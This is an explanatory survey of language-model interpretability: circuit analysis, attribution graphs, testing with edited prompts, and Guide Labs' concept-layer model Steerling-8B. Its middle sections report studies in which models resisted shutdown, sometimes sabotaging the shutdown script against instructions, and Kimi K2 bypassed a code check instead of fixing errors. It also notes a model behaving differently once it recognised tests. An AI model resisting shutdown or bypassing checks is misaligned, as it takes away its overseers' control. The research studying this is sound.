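Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found such backups in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where they used patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Over 100,000 such sentences, it ranked the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) later measured an accuracy of only 79.7%, presumably because it also counted an answer as wrong when the model ranked some other word above both names.

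Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer with a variant called path patching. It replaces a head's output only where that output directly reaches a chosen later part of the model, which excludes any influence that passes through other heads. They got the replacement values by running the model on the same sentences with three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

Three heads in the late layers had a large positive effect on the logits. At the end of the sentence they attended mostly to "Mary", and further tests showed that they copy whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. Four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads, stop the name movers from attending to "John". They pass on which name was repeated and where it first appeared, and the position matters more.

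The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on heads that detect the repetition. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads detect the repetition by attending to the word after the first "John", which they can locate because previous token heads have marked it as following "John". Together, these groups carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

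Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the right answer, so a word score could show that the second "John" is important, but not that it works by steering attention away from the first "John".

Negative name mover heads and backup heads complete the circuit of 26 heads. The negative name movers make the name they attend to a less likely output, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over their function. The researchers added the eight most influential of these backup heads to the circuit.

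To test the circuit as a whole, they disabled everything outside it by replacing each outside head's output with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. If F is the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit, then

|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46,

which is 13% of the model's 3.56. The circuit therefore achieved 87% of the model's performance, a result that Wang and colleagues count as evidence of faithfulness. Yet a smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads came even closer, with a gap of 0.1. A high score on this test can't show that a circuit includes every part the model uses.

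They therefore added a test they call completeness, which is unrelated to the property of word scores with the same name. If a model has two separate circuits that can each do the task, finding one is enough to reproduce the output but leaves out half of the mechanism. To detect this, they disabled a set of heads K in both the circuit and the full model and compared the results:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|.

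The gap was small when they disabled random sets of heads or whole groups of heads, but it reached 3.09, or 87% of the normal logit difference, when they searched for the sets that made it largest. They also left the feed-forward blocks unexplained, although the model could not do the task when they disabled all of those blocks after the first layer.

Knowing about the circuit led to a successful prediction. Since the model picks the name that isn't repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model favored the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. Still, their work showed that researchers could trace a natural piece of language processing through a real model, from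 input words to output, at least roughly.

### Building an attribution graph

That circuit was made of whole attention heads, which Ameisen and colleagues think are too coarse because the same head does many unrelated jobs on different texts. Individual neurons have a similar problem, possibly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many of them. An attribution graph is made of internal features instead, and it explains one output token for one prompt rather than a whole task.

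The features come from a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, which the researchers train to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. If xˡ is the list of numbers at some position before the feed-forward block in layer l, the activations of that layer's features are

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ),

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder then predicts the output of the feed-forward block in layer l from the features in that layer and all earlier ones:

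ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} aᵏ.

Training adjusts the matrices to bring ŷˡ close to the true output, with a penalty for activating many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 are active at an average token. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as texts about Texas, and researchers label them by reading the passages that activate them most strongly.

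Substituting the transcoder for all the feed-forward blocks gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. On an 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for half of the prompts, in a test set that excluded the easiest predictions. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a local version. They keep the original model's attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction was wrong. The local version gives exactly the same output as the original only because of these corrections, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way.

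The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the rate at which the target's input changes with it. This is the gradient × input score from the previous section, applied to internal features as well as to words. In an ordinary model such a score can mislead because the gradient changes along the way. Here the researchers have frozen everything between two features that could bend the relationship, so the direct effect is a straight line, and the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold.

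The weight itself is a sum over the layers to which the source feature writes:

w(s→t) = Σₗ d(s, l)ᵀ J(l) e(t).

Here d(s, l) is what the source feature adds at layer l, J(l) describes how the frozen attention and the running total carry it to the target's layer and position, and e(t) is the pattern the target responds to. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced them.

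Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and add up the strengths of all the paths between each pair of nodes. If A is now the matrix of scaled edges, the result is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where A² covers the two-step paths, A³ the three-step paths and so on. Nodes with little total influence on the answer are dropped. This usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes at a cost of about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes", such as all the features to do with Texas.

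The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original. To check it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and see whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts. In one test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. In another, a disturbance had similar effects on the replacement and the original one layer later, but the effects diverged increasingly in later layers. Short links in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains, where these differences can build up.

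Some of these checks are easier to pass than they seem. The experiments hold attention weights at their original values, so they can't reveal effects that work by changing attention. They also block knock-on effects within the layers where the researchers intervene, which guarantees some of the agreement between features. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's output.

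### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", at 98% probability. In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" and, to a lesser extent, "state" activate features for Texas. Separately, features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capital cities in general. Together, the Texas and capital-city features raise the logit of "Austin", both directly and through features that promote that word specifically. The graph also has a shortcut edge from "Dallas" to the features that promote "Austin".

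The model appears to use both two-step reasoning and a direct association. Experiments that suppressed groups of features supported the main steps of this account. When the Dallas features were suppressed, activity in the Texas features also dropped sharply, but the say-a-capital features stayed largely active, and the model named other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Suppressing the say-a-capital features led the model to continue with something other than a capital.

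Lindsey and colleagues then swapped the intermediate step. They found features for California by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Returning to the Dallas prompt, they pushed the Texas features to a negative multiple of their usual activation and switched on the California features. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said "Dallas". They repeated the experiment with features from prompts about other places:

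| Features that replaced Texas | Scaling of the new features | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

These results are hard to explain if the model only had a table linking cities to capitals. The later part of the computation finds the capital of whichever place the researchers insert, even an empire that ended centuries ago. But the experiments don't show how much of the original "Austin" came from the two-step route and how much from the shortcut. The researchers set features to values well outside their normal range, and had to intervene especially strongly for places that aren't US states, so the inserted step may have overridden a shortcut that normally matters.

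Word scores for the same prompt would probably be high for "Dallas" and "capital" and lower for "state". Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes the answer to "Sacramento", which is useful to know when rewriting the prompt. But as with the two models compared earlier, neither result shows whether the model worked out the state first.

The graph can also provide a score for each word, because the input tokens are among its nodes. A token's total influence is the sum of the strengths of all paths from it to the answer. An attribution graph therefore contains an input attribution and also shows how each word affected the answer. In practice the scores are incomplete, because some of the influence on the answer starts at error nodes instead of words. In one example from the 18-layer model, the words accounted for 61% of the influence.

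Attribution graphs can also miss input words whose removal would change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The second "Aunt" matters because it directs attention to the word that followed the first one. Since the graph treats attention weights as fixed, it shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and was copied. A leave-one-out score for the second "Aunt" would very likely be high. Input attribution in a graph therefore measures something different from a removal score, and it is the worse measure for this prompt.

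An intermediate step can also be a word the model hasn't written yet. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break. The model normally wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned ending had influenced the words leading up to it. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which could mean that the model doesn't always plan or that the transcoder lacked the right features.

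### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even there they think they captured only a small part of the mechanism. The low success rate is a serious drawback for anyone who needs to explain a particular answer, because they can't switch to another prompt. Removal methods at least return a score for every output, though it may not be a good one.

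Attention is one of the main reasons tracing fails. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that it wrote "B" because of features on the letter B in the prompt, but not how the model identified option B, 1945, as correct. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found features that mark a correct option, but they had to guess at much of the rest.

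Error nodes can hide even more of the computation. In one test, a user asked for malware in deliberately garbled spelling and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little such text in training, and unusual prompts are often the ones that most need explaining.

A graph also includes only active features, although the answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that are active by default and push it to decline a question, and recognising a famous name switches them off. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher has to know why those features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found out by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin", but choosing that comparison requires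 suspecting the mechanism in advance.

It can also be hard to tell what a feature means. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and each feature covered only some of the cases. In arithmetic, where they could check every two-digit sum, they discovered that they had mislabelled several features. For example, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be even less reliable in vaguer areas, such as the many kinds of refusal. The same group also used graphs to study a model trained to hide a goal, where a wrong label could matter more.

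### Extensions since 2025

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote an open-source library for tracing circuits, which Anthropic released. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode jointly replicated and extended the method on other models. Training a cross-layer transcoder still takes a lot of compute, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for doing it at scale. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the open tools to study the kind of planning seen in the rabbit couplet.

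Ameisen and colleagues suggested tracing attention by dividing the score behind each attention weight among pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. In the Aunt Sally example, such a pair could link the second "Aunt" to the record that "Aunt" came before "Sally". But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Neuronpedia now offers graphs that trace attention, using a tool from the research group OpenMOSS. Tracing attention fills the largest gap in the original method, although a graph with more kinds of edges is harder to read.

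The graphs may become easier to read if language models do part of the work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses models to label the features and sort them into supernodes, which Ameisen and colleagues had to do by hand. The annotations were useful, but the test covered only one model and 15 reference graphs, and the grouping ignored where features were active and how they influenced one another. Someone still has to check the resulting account, since a model's fluent label can mislead as much as a person's.

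The graph can also end at a concept inside the model instead of an output token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the steps that lead to a chosen concept, as measured by a probe. A researcher could use this to learn how the model came to represent Texas, whatever it went on to answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing the feature will alter the model's behaviour.

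The method has also spread beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds graphs for models that take images as well as words, and *DifFRACT* (2026) builds them for models that generate images. *DifFRACT* also compares groups of features chosen from the graph with groups chosen by correlation, meaning features that are often active together. The researchers changed these groups to overcome an image model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. The groups from the graph corrected the colour more often and ruined the object less often, though they still ruined a third of the objects on one model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

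## The case for testing the model with edited prompts

Tracing requires access to a model's internals and a lot of manual work, and it often fails. Rewriting the prompt and running the model again is often an easier way to find out what in the prompt caused an answer.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines a mistake Google's model Gemma-3-27B made when a user asked it to explain a script. The script contained a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma may have failed to follow the arithmetic, or the names may have misled it by suggesting a range. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" helps distinguish these explanations because it doesn't change the arithmetic.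 Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 runs with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the new ones. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

The method is to state a hypothesis about what in the prompt causes a behaviour, write two prompts that differ only in that respect, run each many times and compare the rates. A single run of each isn't enough, because the model's answers vary from run to run. If the behaviour appears in a share p₁ of n runs with one prompt and p₂ of n runs with the other, the standard error of the difference is about

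√[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ].

For Gemma the difference is 83 percentage points and the standard error is 7, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Even if a behaviour never appears in 100 runs, its true rate could be as high as about 3%.

### Rewriting instead of deleting

A leave-one-out score also comes from editing the prompt, but deleting a word is a cruder edit. Deleting "max" from the script would break the code, and a different answer might only show that Gemma was reacting to the broken code. The renamed version is an ordinary script. Rewriting a prompt can also add missing information. If a model misbehaves because its instructions omit which of two goals comes first, deleting words one at a time won't reveal the problem.

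The researcher only needs to count the model's replies, without seeing its internals or probabilities, so the method works on a model that a company offers only through a chat window. Repeated queries can provably answer some questions about how a model behaves on other inputs better than word scores can.

However, an edited prompt tests only what someone thought to test, whereas a program that scores words covers the whole prompt. Karvonen and colleagues partly automated the choice of what to test with a system called CHIVE, in which a second language model looks for unexpected behaviour in the first model's replies and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, for about $1–2. They trust the measured rates but not the second model's explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong. They also screen out edits that change several things at once.

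### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) used this method in their Google DeepMind study of shutdown resistance. In their setup, based on one from Palisade Research, the model runs a script to get each maths problem and must submit all its answers at the end. The third time it runs the script, it sees a notice that the next call will shut down the machine, so a model that carries on as instructed can't submit its answers.

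Rajamanoharan and Nanda began with the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted. When it failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress. This led them to suspect that it couldn't tell which instruction took priority. They tested the idea with the two prompts described earlier and three other versions of the experiment:

| What the model faced | Complied at once |
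|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Under this measure, any action other than immediately running the script counts as non-compliance, so the 93% of runs that failed in the first row include some in which Gemini only tried to submit its answers early. In the second row, the failures ranged from looking around the file system to trying to disable the shutdown script.

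The clarified instruction gave shutdown priority, but it also told Gemini to keep running the script, because in some runs Gemini had apparently treated doing nothing as the way to accept shutdown. Giving shutdown priority may therefore not account for the whole rise from 84% to 100%.

The last two rows are better evidence against a survival drive. The threat of replacement should have made such a drive stronger, and finishing the maths should not have removed it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. But of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the instruction to allow shutdown, 89% included speculation that the notice might be part of the real challenge. If Gemini treated the whole setting as a puzzle, the threat of replacement was a weak test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference for survival could remain, and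 say that the setting is too confusing to measure one.

A one-week project published by BlueDot repeated part of the experiment with Palisade's code. The model o4-mini sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instruction to allow shutdown, but never did so with Google DeepMind's wording.

### Palisade's reply

Clearer instructions did not work as well in Palisade's own experiments. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to. Surprisingly, models obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message.

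In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task. The rate fell to 2% when it was told that this instruction took priority over any other. The 97% figure presumably comes from a version with the instruction in the system prompt.

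Thorstad's conclusion that the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen seems too generous, because it relies on results with the instruction in the user's message. When the instruction was in the system prompt, Palisade also found a rate of 23.4% for o4-mini. His other cautions are harder to dismiss: this was a single task, and nobody would have come to harm if the model had kept running.

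Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their version of the setting and found them less effective than their own prompts. They took this as further evidence that the behaviour depends on wording. It also means a developer can write an instruction that looks clear and still not get compliance.

Palisade and Google DeepMind disagree less than it appears. One of Palisade's authors replied that the group had never claimed that models have a survival drive, and that he and Nanda both attribute the resistance to shutdown largely to a drive to complete the task. The title of Palisade's paper also gives incomplete tasks as the cause. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Palisade's work as a study of self-preservation that lacked controls for simpler explanations, a description that fits poorly with that reply. They also argue more generally that a claim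 about behaviour needs different evidence from a claim about its cause. By that standard, Palisade's finding that some models sabotage shutdown against instructions still stands, because Google DeepMind's experiments explain the behaviour but don't show that it didn't happen.

Palisade's author disputes how much the clarified instruction explains, arguing that researchers can find a prompt to remove any particular behaviour, so finding one doesn't show why the behaviour occurred. The objection applies to the third row of the table, since a firm enough order could stop the resistance whatever its cause. It is weaker against the last row, where the instructions stayed the same and the conflict disappeared.

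Even the last row fits the earlier commenter's suggestion that the model recognises that staying on is useful, because staying on no longer helps with the task once the model has submitted its answers. Nanda accepts that models may reason this way about a task they have been given, but thinks this is much less dangerous than a goal that persists across tasks, because developers can add an overriding rule to the prompt. The commenter thinks the danger is much the same if a model reaches the same conclusion again in every task, and expects training on longer tasks to strengthen the tendency. They disagree about whether overriding rules will keep working on more capable models, which experiments on Gemini 2.5 Pro can't settle.

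### Changing the supposed cause

An edit gives better evidence if it changes the supposed cause without telling the model whether to do the behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026) describes such a test on Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had a simple coding task, committing a file to a library, but an automatic check blocked the commit because the library already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model disobeyed its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors.

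The model's rate of cheating fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. When asked about the situation in the third person, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, which it sometimes should have done if it had misunderstood the job. The researchers call the cheating laziness. To test whether the model knew the developer would disapprove, they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It was no more likely to choose the narrow review after cheating, so they found no substantial evidence that it knew, but they concede that the test may have confused it.

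A behaviour can also have several causes. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's documents included a legal review revealing that its main client used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, and in none when the legal review contained only mundane material. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%. Other single edits, such as reducing the legal concerns, lowered it by about a third as much, and the rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers combined several edits.

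The effects were not additive. Replacing Myanmar with Sweden made no difference while the other motives were present, but lowered the rate once several of them had been removed. Testing one factor at a time can therefore miss a cause, for the same reason that leave-one-out scores can miss a fact that appears in two sentences.

How often Kimi K2.5 disclosed the problem also depended on the recipient. It did so in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 23% when writing to a regulator and 11% when writing to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake influences the model. That is plausible, but changing the recipient also changes what sort of email would be normal, and they warn that it can be hard to know what an edit has changed. In the comments on *Why did my model do that?*, one of the researchers acknowledged that their explanation of another case,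 in which o3 seemed confused about what the user wanted, was consistent with the evidence but "far from conclusive".

*Model Incrimination* (2026) responds to this difficulty by requiring several independent experiments to point to the same cause, since nobody has the true answer to check against. Otherwise, its procedure is much like the one used on Gemini, in which researchers read the model's reasoning to form hypotheses and then change the setting to test them.

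### Simple methods first

Google DeepMind cites the shutdown study as one example in its argument for pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers use more complex methods only when simpler ones, such as prompting and reading a model's reasoning, have failed. Internal methods would have taken a lot of resources to run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the researchers tried the simpler methods and stopped when they worked.

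The argument rests partly on disappointing results at Google DeepMind. The team there spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into internal features, and judged them largely by how accurately they reproduced the activations. It now thinks judging them this way was a mistake, because nobody knew how much accuracy a useful explanation required. The researchers had also expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team now wants each project tested on a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. Correctly predicting the effect of an edited prompt can be such a task.

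Simple methods can still involve a model's internals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it was also better at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses this as a case where a simple intervention beat more complex methods. Rewording the tests would have been an awkward substitute, since making a test harder to recognise may mean changing most of the scenario.

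One critic objects that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton could not have named the uses of mechanics in advance. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do. A more immediate problem is deciding when a simple method has worked. 100% compliance is enough for someone who only needs Gemini to shut down, but not for someone who wants to know what Gemini will do under instructions that nobody has tested.

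Reading a model's activations may not help predict which prompt edits will change its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Adding output from three tools that describe activations in words or as lists of internal features did not improve its predictions for either of the two models studied. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited content and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's descriptions included a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The experiment excluded activation patching because it would have been too close to running the edit itself, and it did not test attribution graphs.

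Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model could just try the edit, so their experiment stands in for harder cases. An investigator may want to know whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so, and there may be no clean edit that would reveal this. Or the model may have acted on live websites, so nobody can rerun the incident exactly as it happened.

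## The case for training models whose attributions hold by design

The methods described so far are applied after a model has been trained, and Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs think this is why the methods' results are hard to trust. Removal methods replace a word with a blank, but ordinary language models aren't trained to interpret the blank. The answer may change because the word is missing or because the new input is unlike the training data, and the score doesn't show which.

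They also attribute the problem with gradients to ordinary training, which does nothing to make a model's response to losing a whole word proportional to its response to a tiny change. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024), who runs Guide Labs, argues more broadly that reverse-engineering finished models has produced plausible-looking explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer.

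### Masked fine-tuning

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions need inherently interpretable models instead of explanations added afterwards (as described in Basu, Patel and colleagues, *Interpretability without actionability*, 2026). A year later, Koh and colleagues proposed classifiers that first predict a set of human-labelled concepts and then predict the answer from those concepts.

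Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, applied the idea to missing words. They used RoBERTa, which learns by restoring words hidden behind a mask token. Such models usually train with about 12% or 15% of the text masked, but a test of word scores may mask all of it. To address this mismatch, their method, masked fine-tuning, leaves half of each training batch intact and masks a random share of the words in the other half, from none to all.

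Masked fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text across 16 classification datasets. To check that the models could also handle masks, the researchers hid every word, which left only the text's length as information. A model should still do as well on such input as one that always picks the most common label. Models with masked fine-tuning met this baseline, but models with ordinary fine-tuning fell below it.

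Madsen, Reddy and Chandar then masked the highest-scoring words step by step and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking random words. On SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences, the average gap was 51.6 points for leave-one-out and 31.8 for integrated gradients. For gradient × input it was −3.7, which is worse than choosing words at random. Leave-one-out had an advantage because, like the test, it measures the effect of masking. They also couldn't show that masked fine-tuning had improved the scores, since their test is invalid on a model without that fine-tuning.

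### Agreement and validity

This approach underlies the two conditions for faithfulness that Madsen and colleagues propose, agreement and validity, which they apply to a stated set of interventions. For agreement, if Δ is the observed change in a logit after an intervention and Δ̂ is the change that the scores predict, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a chosen tolerance. The prediction has to come from the scores alone, without running the model on the altered input. Validity requires that training covered this kind of intervention. By these standards, gradients usually fail on agreement, while methods that insert an arbitrary blank fail on validity.

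Whether an attribution holds depends on which interventions are in the set. In the "not bad" example, the leave-one-out scores of 3 and 2 are by definition the effects of hiding each word alone. Added together, they predict a fall of 5 when both words are hidden, but the rating falls by only 1. Training on masked inputs doesn't remove such interactions between words.

Madsen and colleagues call a whole model inherently interpretable only if it meets three further conditions: the scored quantities must be part of the computation that produces the output, their descriptions must be accurate, and together they must account for at least a stated share of the prediction.

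### Making a missing word familiar

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B to meet these conditions and released it in February 2026. In August it was the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026).

Most language models learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. Steerling is a masked diffusion model, which learns to restore tokens hidden at random. If M is the set of masked positions, training minimises

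−(1/|M|) Σ log p(xᵢ | masked text),

where the sum runs over the positions in M and xᵢ is the original token. The share of masked tokens varies, so the model practises on everything from nearly complete text to nearly blank text. To write an answer, it starts with a block of 64 masks, fills in the token it is most confident about, and repeats until the block is full.

A researcher who masks a word in the prompt is therefore giving Steerling a kind of input it has seen throughout training. This remained true when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions, because it masked the user's message as well as the reply. LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model whose recipe the company adapted, masks only the reply at this stage.

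However, a mask stands for a hidden word, which is different from there being no word. If the surrounding text makes the hidden word easy to predict, masking it may hardly change the answer, even though replacing it with another word would.

### Splitting a logit into concepts

Steerling's other unusual part is a concept layer between the last transformer layer and the step that computes the logits. It splits the list of numbers at each position, h, into three parts:

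h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of about 33,000 "known" concepts, which have labels, and u is a weighted sum of about 100,000 concepts that the model discovers for itself. Each concept is a learned list of numbers, and its weight at a given position is its activation, between 0 and 1. The remainder, ε, is whatever the concepts leave out. Since a logit is a weighted sum of the entries in h, it splits in the same way:

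ℓ(y) = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + ε·W(y),

where W(y) holds the weights for output token y. A known concept with activation a and list K contributes a × K·W(y).

Suppose "Austin" has a logit of 9, with 4 from a concept for Texas, 3 from one for capital cities, 1.5 from discovered concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Setting the Texas activation to zero while holding everything else fixed lowers the logit by exactly 4, so the attribution matches the effect of this intervention with no error. Later in training, Guide Labs limited the layer to 32 known and 128 discovered concepts per position, which keeps the list of contributions short enough to read.

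The labels are generated automatically. A language model wrote about 500 million tags for 44 million passages, software grouped the tags into concepts, and a smaller model labelled the whole training text. Training rewards Steerling for activating a concept somewhere in a passage labelled with that concept. It also pushes the discovered concepts to cover what the known ones miss, and randomly drops the remainder so that the model relies on it less.

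The split would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless, because ε is defined as whatever they leave out. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the split would be useless if the remainder made up most of the total, so they measure the concepts' share, ignoring plus and minus signs. This share was 88% for the base model and 89% after instruction training, including the discovered concepts, which had no labels during training.

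Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the remainder from the finished model had little effect on several benchmarks. But smaller models trained without the remainder lost enough capability that the company kept it in Steerling.

### What the design costs

Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens, using 320 A100 GPUs for about three weeks, and then on another 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code. These are its average benchmark scores and those of the models Guide Labs compared it with:

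| Model | Base model, 7 benchmarks | Instruction-trained, 6 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average for the other base models, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. That average is 57.8, and the gap is closer to 11%. They don't give a similar figure for the instruction-trained version, which is 26% below its competitors' average of 45.4.

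These gaps have several possible causes, including the smaller training budget. To isolate the effect of the concept layer, Guide Labs trained autoregressive models (the usual kind, which predict the next token) and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. Training compute, C, ranged over three orders of magnitude, and in each group the lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power of C. Adding the layer changed the exponent from −0.060 to −0.070 for autoregressive models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models.

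A more negative exponent means faster improvement, so there is no sign that the layer hurts performance more at larger scales. The layer takes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, compared with 4% in Steerling. This handicaps the smallest models and makes the curve look steeper, so Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the layer helps. They describe the increase in loss from the layer as a small, fixed offset, but they don't give its size at equal compute in the main text.

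The experiment also doesn't measure how much performance drops with masked training, the drop that matters most for word scores. Word scores depend on masked training, and an autoregressive model with a concept layer still has no baseline familiar from its training. Madsen and colleagues deliberately avoid comparing the autoregressive models with the diffusion models, whose losses they calculate differently.

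Heavy masking can hurt performance. As the typical share of masked tokens rose from 20% to 80% during the main training run, Steerling's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell about a quarter below its peak, finishing at 29.8%. A short further run with an even spread of masking raised the score to 41.6%, while the same run with heavy masking lowered it to 28.0%.

### No direct test of the word scores

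The main text of the Steerling paper reports no quantitative test of input attribution, only one example of a prompt with higher-scoring words shaded more darkly. All four of its interpretability measures concern the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues therefore don't show that Steerling's word scores meet the agreement condition they set, or are more faithful than an ordinary model's. The closest evidence is the earlier work on RoBERTa, which was used to classify text rather than generate it.

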